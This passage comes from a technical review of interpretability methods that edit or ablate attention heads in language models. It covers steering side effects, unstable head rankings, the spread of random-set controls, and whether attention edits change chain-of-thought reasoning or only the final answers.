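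Das found losses of at least a tenth in 75.8% of combinations when editing Ultravox with a bias of 5. Applying the same bias to random heads in the same layers caused losses that large in 54.7% of combinations. The comparison with Llama is rough because the edits and tasks differ, but a bias of 5 is clearly a strong intervention.

Displacing attention can make a model worse at other tasks. Under a somewhat stronger version of the same steering, Llama's accuracy on 100 school maths problems fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of its answers included a false claim that necessary information was missing. For example, one problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the steered model's answer was that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

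Luo and colleagues then tested whether steering needs this displacement by removing the parts of the vector that affect attention most. The steering almost disappeared, so some attention has to move. They therefore developed SKOP, a more selective method that removes only the parts that tend to move attention out of the focus set. It does this in the fifth of heads where this displacement is worst and uses the original vector in the rest. The table compares SKOP with simpler alternatives for steering towards truthful answers. The last column averages accuracy on maths and common-sense questions.

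| Steering applied | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector in every head | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering in the worst fifth of heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Original vector, shortened in the worst fifth | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The third row is a useful control because it uses the same heads as SKOP and vectors of the same length, with only the directions changed. Truthfulness is almost the same in both rows, but accuracy on other tasks is 26 points higher with SKOP. Most of the damage therefore comes from directions that contribute little to the steering. Luo and colleagues think the remaining effect comes mainly from moving attention within the focus set, though they have not ruled out other routes.

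Some of the attention displaced in Ultravox could likewise be a side effect that contributes little to the steering. Das measured only whether the model described the right speaker, so the audio experiments don't show what else the edit damaged.

### Different rankings find different heads

The gaze score from the comic-strip experiments averages $A_{k,k}$ without dividing by the head's total attention to the audio. A head can therefore score well by attending heavily to all six speakers. Suppose one head always gives 10% of its attention to each speaker, while another gives 3% to the speaker in the question and 0.2% to each of the others. The first head gets the higher gaze score, 0.10 to 0.03, although its attention doesn't depend on the question. Selectivity divides by the total, so it ranks the second head higher, 0.75 to 0.17.

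Das compared the top hundred heads under each score.

| Model | Heads in common | Steering with selective heads | Steering with gaze-score heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

In SALMONN, two sets of attention heads that share only 37 heads both steer the model well, so it is risky to call the heads picked out by a single ranking "the heads that track the speaker".

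Editing the gaze-score heads also made Ultravox fail in an unusual way, with 69.7% of its descriptions matching no speaker, compared with 40.0% without an edit and 1.0% with the selective heads edited. The cause is still unknown. It could be depth, since the gaze-score heads are in layer 6 on average and the selective ones are in layer 23, but Das did not test random heads at the shallower depth. In another test, Das split the hundred selective heads into two halves at similar depths, one with 2.5 times as much attention to the audio as the other. The two halves steered almost equally well, at 68.7% and 67.7%.

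Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much such rankings depend on the details of the procedure. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. Switching between comics and photographs left a median of 84 of the 100 in place, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the token positions used to measure attention left 49.

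### Random sets vary widely

Researchers often support their choice of heads by showing that it beats a random set from the same layers. Das found that the result can depend heavily on which random set they draw. In Ultravox, five random sets of 29 heads, each matched layer by layer to the same selected subset, steered the model in 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5%, 38.3% and 65.0% of trials. The selected subset reached 38.3%, so it could look anywhere from 37.5 points better than random to 26.7 points worse, depending on the draw. But in Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3% and 15.8%.

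Testing more recordings would not solve this problem, because the variation is between sets of heads. A confidence interval that reflects only the choice of recordings leaves it out. Kadir and Sonntag instead rank the selected set among many random ones. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as well as the selected set, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random set, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5, since a set no better than random will do better than the random one half the time. With five random sets, $p$ can fall to 0.17, and with twenty to 0.048.

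There is little doubt about the main result in Ultravox. Ten random sets of 100 heads, matched to the selective heads' layers, scored between 0.7% and 66.3%, averaging 25.0%, far below the selective heads' 99.0%. Such wide variation between random sets is a serious problem when the difference between the two sets being compared is small.

Das looked for earlier measurements of this variation and found none, but Xu (2026) had published some a few months before in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu ablated random heads as a control for ablating heads that continue a repeated sequence. Pythia 1B normally got 4.05% of the test sequences right. Ablating the first random draw of heads raised this to 36.05%, and eight more draws gave between 0.65% and 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, the same eight draws gave between 0.75% and 1.95%. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the large effects in Pythia.

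Kadir and Sonntag's results raise doubts about the comic-strip experiments themselves, where the random control of 14.6% came from a single draw. They used the same model and the same bias of 10,000, but a different task. The model saw four photographs in a grid and chose one of four letters. For each set of heads, they steered once towards the photograph that supported the correct answer $c$ and once towards a photograph for a wrong answer $d$, and measured the difference in the probability of $c$:

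$$P(c \mid \text{steer to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d)$$

None of the twelve sets of selected heads did significantly better than random sets from the same layers (the lowest $p$ was 0.14). Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The heads chosen the same way as in the original gaze experiment scored −0.003.

This means that the contrast between 83.1% and 14.6% needs many more random draws before it can show how special the gaze heads are. The original result could still hold, since free descriptions of comic panels may depend on different heads than a choice between letters does. The choice of heads may also matter less with a bias as strong as 10,000, which overrides where the edited heads would normally attend. A pilot test with weaker biases suggested that several selected sets steered better than random ones.

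### Heads that steer and heads the model needs

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model depends on the selected heads by stopping each set from attending to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about it. They subtracted the effect of the same intervention on an unrelated image.

Here the choice of heads made a clear difference. Blocking the most important set, chosen by its attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck," lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.126. Blocking a random set from the same layers had an average effect of about zero across 250 such sets. Blocking the heads chosen as in the gaze experiment, by their attention from the last token of the prompt, had no measurable effect.

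The result was similar when the researchers hid only one region of a grid from each set of heads. Hiding the region with the answer did far more harm than hiding another region for heads chosen by attention from the question's words or from the model's answer. It made almost no difference for heads chosen by attention from the last token. Most other models they tested showed the same pattern, but in Qwen3.5-9B the heads chosen as in the gaze experiment mattered about as much as the others.

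A set of heads can therefore be a good place to intervene even if the model doesn't depend on it. The reverse is also possible, since steering the set with the largest blocking effect worked no better than steering its random controls (0.148 against an average of 0.147).

### Errors in the intervention

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common way to ablate a head does not ablate a head at all. An attention layer with $H$ heads adds their contributions together:

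$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Here $z_h$ is head $h$'s weighted sum of values, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is its output projection. Ablating head 3 means setting $z_3$ to zero. An existing program that Huang examined instead set a head-sized slice of $y$ to zero. Every head contributes to that slice, so the program removed a little of each head's contribution to $y$ and left most of head 3's in place.

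Huang compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model had to finish a repeated four-word sequence. The methods' estimates of how much each head mattered had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The wrong version runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking.

An error in preparing the input can also lead to a false conclusion about heads. Bunny-3B's score of 8.3% in the gaze experiment may be an example. Das repeated the test with the same comics and got 36.7% to 45.8%, depending on the layout and the ranking. When Das cropped the wide strips to a central square, which removes four of the six panels and about half of the other two, the score fell to between 14.2% and 15.8%, and the heads no longer followed the question. Das cannot tell whether the original experiment cropped its images this way, so the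 8.3% score is weak evidence that the model lacks gaze heads.

### Effects that are not specific to a task

With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five, so these heads matter for the task.

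Huang also measured the heads' effect on simple addition, to see whether they matter specifically for copying words. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop for copying. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even before the ablation, so the drop looks more like general disruption than the loss of an ability to add.

The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). Huang had decided in advance to repeat the test once with 500 examples per task instead of 200. In the repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274, while the effect on copying remained far above both random controls. The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling the five GPT-2 heads "copying heads", even though they clearly had more effect on copying than random heads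 did. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads did affect copying much more than addition ($p = 0.001$).

Accuracy would have been a poor measure for either task. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could make it considerably less confident without changing any answers. On addition, accuracy was already zero, so it could not fall.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

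If a head selects addition, for example, its output might be able to make the model add in a prompt that asks for subtraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence comes in four kinds:

- Necessity means that ablating the head damages performance on the task.
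- Decodability means that a simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
- Repair means that restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer means that moving the output to another prompt changes which computation the model performs.

Questions about times, such as what time it is two hours after noon, were one of the most promising cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats and damaged other tasks much less. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, but restoring it where the model writes the answer repaired only 6%, so the head contributes mainly while the model processes the question.

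Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt that asked for time addition to one that asked for time subtraction. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. But it rose by 1.338 nats when both prompts asked for the same computation, so the increase is not good evidence that the head carries an instruction to add. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones. The head's output contained general information about the first prompt, which is unsurprising because the head is in the model's first layer and its input has not been processed by any other layer.

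In Quirke's main comparison, all eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test failed the transfer test. In five cases, the first prompt's answer became less likely or stayed about as likely as before. In the other three, the controls changed its likelihood about as much.

These negative results would be stronger if the method had succeeded in a comparable case where the researcher knew that the computation could be transferred. Quirke's positive controls only partly meet this need:

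- Adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not say which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero.
- In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar vector did override the prompt, raising the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random vector. This worked in only one of three training runs. The other two had not formed a compact internal state that could be moved.

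The main experiments moved an attention head's output in a large model whose prompt asked for a different computation. Neither control did this, so the method may be unable to detect a transferable state in that setting. Quirke also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 questions per task, and did not test whether several heads and MLPs carry the computation together.

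Some explanations of a head's role also don't require its output to transfer to other prompts. A head could contribute to addition by keeping track of the numbers in its own prompt, even if its output would be useless anywhere else. The decision heads in the persuasion experiments only copy an option, so they don't need to carry an instruction that works in other prompts. A failed transfer is evidence against the claim that a head carries a reusable computation, but the head may still be necessary for the answer.

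## Does a changed answer mean changed reasoning?

Suppose a model gets a logic problem wrong, then gets it right after a researcher makes it attend more to one of the rules. The model may now be applying the rule, or it may have copied a word from the rule or simply become more likely to answer "true". The new answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

"Reasoning" can mean either the computation inside the model or the chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this text plays an important part in producing the answer but does not faithfully explain the computation behind it. An attention edit can change the computation, the text or both.

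### Routes that leave the inference alone

An edit can produce a new answer without a new inference in at least four ways.

A chain of thought usually states a conclusion before the model gives its final answer, and the model may simply copy that conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that an explicit statement such as "the answer is X" largely determines the final answer, while the steps before it matter less. If so, an edit that shifts attention to a different statement can change the answer without the model redoing any step.

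An edit may change the answer's format. If a test counts only answers written inside a box, an edit that makes the model use the box more reliably will raise the model's score.

An answer may change because the model's confidence shifts slightly. Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 47% and "true" 45%. Adding 0.1 to the logit of "true" would reverse their order. An edit that did this on every problem would change the answer only where the probabilities were already close. If "true" was usually right in those cases, the edit would look like it had improved the model's reasoning.

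Finally, the edit may change when the model stops, which affects how much reasoning it does but not how it carries out any step.

Reasoning can also change while the answer stays the same. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) changed the activations of 7% of a model's heads after each written step. In one example, the unedited model was about to start working backwards from the goal, while the edited model kept working forwards and still reached the correct answer.

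Some written steps may not affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model typically settles on an answer abruptly, often within a single step and well before its reasoning ends. The later steps don't change the probability of that answer. In an example from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the answer was already clear from the model's activations at the first step, although the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term". An edit that rewrites such steps changes the text but probably not the inference behind the answer.

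### One altered number in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, have the best evidence that attention can determine how a model computes a step. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers. They standardised the chains of thought so that only the numbers differed. For 111 + 435, the central part is:

$$111 + 400 = 511, \quad 511 + 30 = 541, \quad 541 + 5 = 546$$

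Kang and colleagues changed the second 511 to 611 and recorded the next sum. If the model uses the number it has just written, the sum should be 641. If it still gives 541, it must be using some other source. The number 641 appears nowhere earlier in the text, so the model can't get it by copying.

The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of the problems. This could mean that it rarely uses the written number. It could also mean that it normally uses the number but turns to another source when the number looks wrong. To distinguish these explanations, Kang and colleagues controlled the attention patterns:

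1. They took 20 other addition problems and recorded the model's attention patterns on the normal text.
2. They altered the same step in those 20 problems and recorded the patterns again.
3. They ran the 256 altered problems with each of the recorded patterns imposed in turn.

| Attention patterns | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from unaltered runs of other problems | 73.3% |
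| Frozen, from altered runs of other problems | 14.7% |

The last row is the control for whether imposing patterns from another problem disturbs the model enough to make it miss the error. Both frozen conditions used patterns from other problems, but only those from unaltered runs raised the rate. Kang and colleagues could not have run this control with each problem's own patterns, because replaying an altered run's patterns in that same run changes nothing.

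Attention therefore strongly affects which source the model uses for the sum, so changing the attention patterns here changes the model's computation as well as its output. The model usually adds 30 to the altered number when it is given patterns from unaltered runs. With patterns from altered runs, it usually gets the original sum some other way.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the altered number, one layer at a time, with the residual stream from a run in which that number was correct. The model mostly followed the altered number when they made the replacement in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original sum when they made it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency, so a replacement after that point avoids detection, and that the model has already settled on its output by the late layers.

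Kang and colleagues also tried to find what marks a number as suspect. Subtracting a "doubt" vector, which other researchers had linked to backtracking, raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered runs was almost unrelated to this vector, and they consider these results inconclusive.

### Testing a step can change its role

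Kang and colleagues conclude that altering a step can change the role it plays. A model may normally compute from a written number but stop using that number once a researcher changes it. In the self-repair described earlier, backup components preserve the output. Here, the model's switch away from the written number also changes whether the text explains the output.

A simpler experiment supports this conclusion without changing attention. The number 511 appears twice in the text. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum in 9.4% of problems, changing only the second altered it in 21.1%, and changing both altered it in every problem. Changing both still leaves a false sum in the text, 111 + 400 = 611, so the model is probably reacting to the disagreement between the copies rather than to the wrong arithmetic. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the total never affected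 the answer given to the user, but changing the last two did in 99.2% of cases.

This complicates a common test of chains of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces the written reasoning with an ellipsis or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer, then checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may never have used the written reasoning, or it may have stopped using it because of the mistake.

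The final answer also doesn't always show what the model did. Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an alteration and found four kinds of continuation. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and an AI model labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | People | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 44 of 60 | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 2 of 60 | 11.7% |
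| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 6 of 60 | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer although its steps implied a wrong one | 8 of 60 | 6.0% |

Three of these end in the right answer, but only the first looks like sound reasoning. Even an explicit correction is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the sum, or it may have written "Wait" because it had already reached the right answer some other way.

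The evidence comes from one easy task that the model may be able to do without writing anything, and the 73.3% applies to only one step. Freezing the attention patterns from unaltered runs generally raised the rate at other steps too, but at the step where the model first states the total, freezing either kind of pattern lowered it. Kang and colleagues suspect that imposing patterns on contents they don't match damages the model's computation. The 73.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often the unedited model uses the number.

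It is also debatable whether the model reasons better with or without the edit. Ignoring a number that contradicts the rest of the text is sensible, and imposing attention patterns from unaltered runs largely prevents the model from doing so. The edit made the text a better guide to the model's computation, but it also made the model get more sums wrong.

### Linking logic rules to their labels

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, edited attention during more demanding reasoning. Their prompts label each rule, as in "Rule14: If something is round then it is red", and the model cites these labels in its written proof. They intended the edit to make each label carry more information about its rule.

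To choose heads, they marked an attention weight as strong if it exceeded 0.04. They then measured how often strong weights form diagonal lines:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}\,H_{i+1,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}}, \qquad H_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{ij} > 0.04 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They selected heads with $D$ above 0.3, typically 7% to 20% of the total. In "anchor heads", tokens attend mainly to themselves. In "copy heads", the tokens of a phrase attend, in sequence, to an earlier occurrence of that phrase.

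For a label at position $i$ and a token of its own rule at position $j$, the edit changes the score to

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + c \times \mathrm{median}(s) + b$$

The default settings are $c = 1$ and $b = 0$. A second part of the edit blocks attention between a label and the other rules. Using the median is odd because the formula weakens the links it should strengthen when a head's median score is negative. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores would also change the edit, even though the head's normal attention would stay the same.

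Nguyen and colleagues applied the edit only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote the proof. A token can't attend to later text, and in the problem to be solved, each label comes just before its rule. A label can therefore attend to its rule only where the label appears again after the rule, as it does in the prompt's worked examples. So the edit may act mainly on those examples, unless it also strengthens links from a rule's text back to its label.

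The table shows accuracy without and with the edit.

| Model | ProofWriter (600 problems) | ProntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.67 → 82.50 | 99.20 → 99.40 | 88.00 → 89.67 | 69.61 → 71.09 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.00 → 67.50 | 92.60 → 93.00 | 51.33 → 54.33 | 64.22 → 64.22 |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.33 → 76.33 | 99.40 → 99.00 | 91.67 → 92.33 | 70.59 → 72.06 |

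Most of the changes are small improvements. With the edit, Qwen3-32B answered 17 more of 600 ProofWriter questions correctly, and Phi-4 answered two more of 300 Logical Deduction questions correctly. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the edit also helped when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to every head or to a different type of head, so the results don't show that anchor and copy heads are essential.

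None of Nguyen and colleagues' tests distinguishes better inference from other ways an edit could raise accuracy. Accuracy is their only performance measure, and ProofWriter has just three possible answers (true, false and unknown), so an edit could raise the score just by making the model answer "unknown" less often. They do show a few proofs in which the edited model applied the right rule where the unedited one applied a wrong one. They report that improvements typically arise this way, but a few selected examples aren't enough to establish how common it is.

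Every written step names its rule, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the edit increases the share of valid steps. It would also be useful to run a control that links each label to the wrong rule. If accuracy still rose, the explanation that labels carry more information about their rules would be wrong.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how sentences in a chain of thought depend on one another. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. They stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions of each later sentence changed.

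No later token could attend to the sentence, so its content could influence later predictions only through words already in the text. Many knockouts block attention from fewer tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) and *CASE* (2026) both note that when a knockout stops only the answer from attending to the question or the instructions, their information can still reach the answer indirectly through the tokens in between, as described earlier.

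In one problem from *Thought Anchors*, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposes 20, counting four binary digits for each 6. It later converts the number another way and gets 19, then concludes that the leading zero doesn't count because 6 is 110 in binary. Blocking attention revealed a link between the decision to recheck the first answer and the point where the two answers conflict, and another between that point and the resolution.

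Because this method keeps the text fixed, it can show that the model's predictions of a later sentence depend on an earlier one, but not what the model would have written without the earlier sentence. Bogdan and colleagues studied that separately. They generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write something else. In a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later decision to go through each step again 32 percentage points more likely. Planning and backtracking sentences generally had more influence on the final answer than calculations did.

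The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They should differ somewhat because continuations also include indirect effects, but the correlation is weak enough that it is risky to infer the structure of the reasoning from blocked attention. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in unfamiliar states.

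The same study also examined "receiver heads", which concentrate the attention of later sentences on a few earlier ones. Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when these were the strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they were other heads from the same layers ($p = 0.02$). With 256 heads ablated, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7%, respectively. This suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but ablating over a quarter of a model's heads also damages much besides one reasoning process.

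### Attention to the end-of-thinking marker

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that save time by ending a model's chain of thought early. These methods insert the marker that reasoning models write between their chain of thought and their answer, but the model may keep reasoning in its answer and later write the marker again. With one such method, DEER, this happened in 33.9% of responses from QwQ-32B and 16.3% from R1-Distill-14B, but under 3% from two other models.

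Koh and colleagues suspected that the models attended too little to the inserted marker, so they added a constant to its attention score in every head while the model wrote its answer. In R1-Distill-14B they added 4, which multiplies the marker's weight relative to other tokens by about 55. The share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Adding the same constant to the score of the marker that opens the reasoning, or of a token ten places before the inserted marker, did not clearly help. Adding it to the score of the token just before the inserted marker made the results worse.

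This is good evidence that attention to the marker affects stopping. Average accuracy also rose, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but not in every group. Among the 178 responses that had continued reasoning, correct answers fell from 155 to 135. Koh and colleagues think the continued reasoning had partly made up for what the early marker cut off, and that the edit suppressed it. In the remaining responses, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the benchmark. The reason for this rise is unclear, but better formatting could be part of it, because Koh and colleagues scored only the last boxed answer.

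Adding text instead of editing attention can also produce this effect. Inserting the marker twice lowered the rate of second markers to 4.4%, and adding a phrase that announces the answer lowered it to 0.1%, both with similar accuracy. Preventing the model from writing another marker made answers longer and less accurate. In QwQ-32B, the attention edit reduced the rate only to 28.0%. This model also wrote extra markers when it skipped the reasoning phase, so Koh and colleagues attribute many of them to a learned habit.

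Changing attention to other text may also affect when the model stops thinking. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) used an attention intervention to test whether QwQ-32B must attend to the question again before it can switch to working through the problem step by step and checking its work. If it must, increasing attention to the question could change the answer by changing how long the model thinks.

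### How answers draw on the reasoning text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined how three distilled DeepSeek R1 models use their reasoning when writing an answer. Answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning text. Some attention heads in the middle layers moved forward through the reasoning as the model wrote its answer.

Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching on pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They patched in the residual stream from the other question at the token where the reasoning stated the answer. This moved the model's preference by up to about half the difference between the two runs. The effect was stronger when the reasoning and the answer both put the number in a box, and they suggest that heads which continue repeated sequences may contribute. The experiment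 confirms that the reasoning text influences the answer, but the model may just have copied the patched token, since that token stated the conclusion.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests copying in vision-language models. When the written reasoning about an image was wrong, deleting its final conclusion left accuracy at only 1.8% to 6.2% across four models, so the earlier text was enough to lead them to a wrong answer. With the conclusion removed, blocking attention to the last remaining statement of a spatial relation changed 10% to 24% of answers, while blocking all attention to the image changed only 2.1% to 9.0%. When the models answered without writing any reasoning, blocking attention to the image changed 26.6% to 53.9% of answers.

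The same study warns against inferring this from attention weights. Answer tokens attended to the image 35% to 46% less after written reasoning, but also 27% to 33% less after meaningless filler text.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes a similar comparison using shuffled reasoning text, to separate attention to the text's content from attention to its position in the prompt. The difference between real and shuffled text was only 0 to 6 percentage points in a very small Qwen3 model, but 7 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 7 to 19 in DeepSeek-R1. The study nevertheless describes some of the text that Qwen3-8B processes as decorative, meaning that it does not affect the answer.

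Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, linked such attention patterns to correctness. For each answer token $i$, they calculated the average position it attends to in the reasoning, where $t_j$ runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end and the weights $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ sum to 1 over the reasoning:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j\,\tilde{a}_{ij}$$

In correct solutions, this position usually moved steadily forward, and attention kept returning to key steps. Three people looked for this pattern in 200 solutions to school maths problems. They found it in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones, and they disagreed about the remaining three solutions.

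The association is strong, but the direction of cause is unclear. A correct chain of thought may be easier to summarise in order. Chen and colleagues also steered models towards the orderly pattern by adding vectors to the models' activations, which improved accuracy by up to 2.6 points. They built these vectors from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions, so the vectors may have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to how the answer attends to the reasoning.

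Evidence of dependence is stronger when a model has to pass intermediate results forward. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in a few internal vectors instead of words. Blocking the answer token's attention to all of these vectors and the markers around them cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8% on problems the model had solved. Corrupting an early input also lowered accuracy, and restoring the first three vectors recovered much of the loss. The vectors therefore carry more than a finished answer, including information that later steps need.

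### Internal computation and written steps

These experiments differ in what the model is free to change, and this limits what they can show about its computation and its text.

| Experiment | What stays fixed | Evidence about internal computation | Evidence about the written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, frozen attention | The text before the next sum | Which source the sum comes from | Whether one step depends on the previous one |
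| Nguyen and colleagues | The prompt | None that separates the possible routes | A few examples of better steps |
| Bogdan and colleagues, blocked attention | The whole text | Which sentences affect later predictions | Links between existing sentences |
| Bogdan and colleagues, new continuations | The text before the chosen sentence | None | How a sentence changes what the model writes next |
| Koh and colleagues | The text up to the inserted marker | Attention to the marker affects stopping | How long the reasoning continues |
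| Zhang and colleagues, patching | The whole text | The stated conclusion influences the answer | Little about the steps that led to it |

Evidence about internal computation is most convincing when different sources of information would lead to different outputs and the model can't simply copy any of them. The altered additions meet this condition, so Kang and colleagues could tell from the next number which source the model had used. The control showed that the content of the attention patterns made the difference. In most of the other experiments, the model could have reached the same result in more than one way.

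To study the written reasoning, a researcher has to let the model keep writing and compare the steps as well as the answers, even when the answer stays the same. Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an altered step, but only with its attention free to change. When they froze attention, they recorded only the next number. A model made to accept 611 might carry the error to the end, or it might correct it a few steps later.

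## What evidence a claim about an attention edit should provide

The five claims set out at the start make different predictions, so a test that supports one may provide no evidence about another. A few checks are enough to show that an edit changes the output, but a claim that it changes the model's reasoning needs a different kind of evidence, which repeating the same accuracy test won't provide.

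### Matching tests to claims

The claim that an edit changes the output (claim 1) depends on the edit working as intended. Huang wrote checks that run before the main ablation experiment to confirm that the program zeroes only the chosen head and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly. For an attention edit, a researcher could check that a bias of zero changes nothing and that the recorded weights match the softmax formula.

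Evidence for a claim about an attention edit should use a graded measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, on examples that were not used to choose the heads or the strength of the edit.

An effect on new examples may still depend on how someone worded the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, propose a score for this. If an intervention has effect $s$ on each of several rewordings of a prompt, the score for that prompt is

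$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The score is 1 if the effect is the same for every rewording and 0 if the effects cancel out. An edit that raises a logit by 2 on half of the rewordings and does nothing on the rest scores 0.5.

To show that the effect comes through the edited attention (claim 2), a researcher should report which positions lost attention, how the effect grows with the strength of the edit, and how well the edit works in many other sets of heads from the same layers. A strong bias can take attention from different places than a weak one, as Das found in audio models, so an effect that appears while the bias is still weak is easier to attribute to the intended shift.

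An effect that grows smoothly with the strength of an edit can still be misleading. Quirke found directions in one head of a Qwen model that carry information about choosing an item from an ordered list. Injecting this information from one prompt into another raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 0.222 nats, and stronger injections raised it more. But the model's preferred answer stayed the same even when the model was nearly undecided, and the rise was about as large when both prompts had the same answer.

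A pathway claim (claim 3) requires separating the named connections from everything else that the edit changes. The researcher can run the edit while restoring the original weights on those connections, or can edit only those connections. Write $A_0$ for accuracy without the edit, $A_E$ for accuracy with the full edit, $A_{-P}$ for accuracy with the named connections restored and $A_P$ for accuracy when only they are different. Then

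$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_E - A_{-P}}{A_E - A_0}, \qquad \text{share reproduced} = \frac{A_P - A_0}{A_E - A_0}$$

These are the freezing and replay tests from earlier, applied to only a few connections. If the named pathway explains the effect, both shares should be close to 1.

Restoring connections is informative only if the explanation covers a small part of what the edit changes, since undoing the whole edit always removes its effect. The share lost is also unreliable when the edit's effect is small. Barez and colleagues use a ratio of this form for activation patching and warn that it can take extreme values when the denominator is near zero. If an edit raises accuracy by 1 point, an error of half a point in $A_{-P}$ changes the share lost by 50 percentage points.

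None of this shows what the unedited model does (claim 4). In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that successful steering identifies a way to control the model, but not necessarily a mechanism the model uses on its own. Testing claim 4 means blocking the named connections in the unedited model, on problems it normally gets right, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from blocking the same number of other connections.

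The damage should also be specific to the task. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target task divided by the sum of the effects on that task and a set of control tasks. By this measure, the five GPT-2 heads that Huang tested on copying and addition would score about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for heads that affected both tasks equally.

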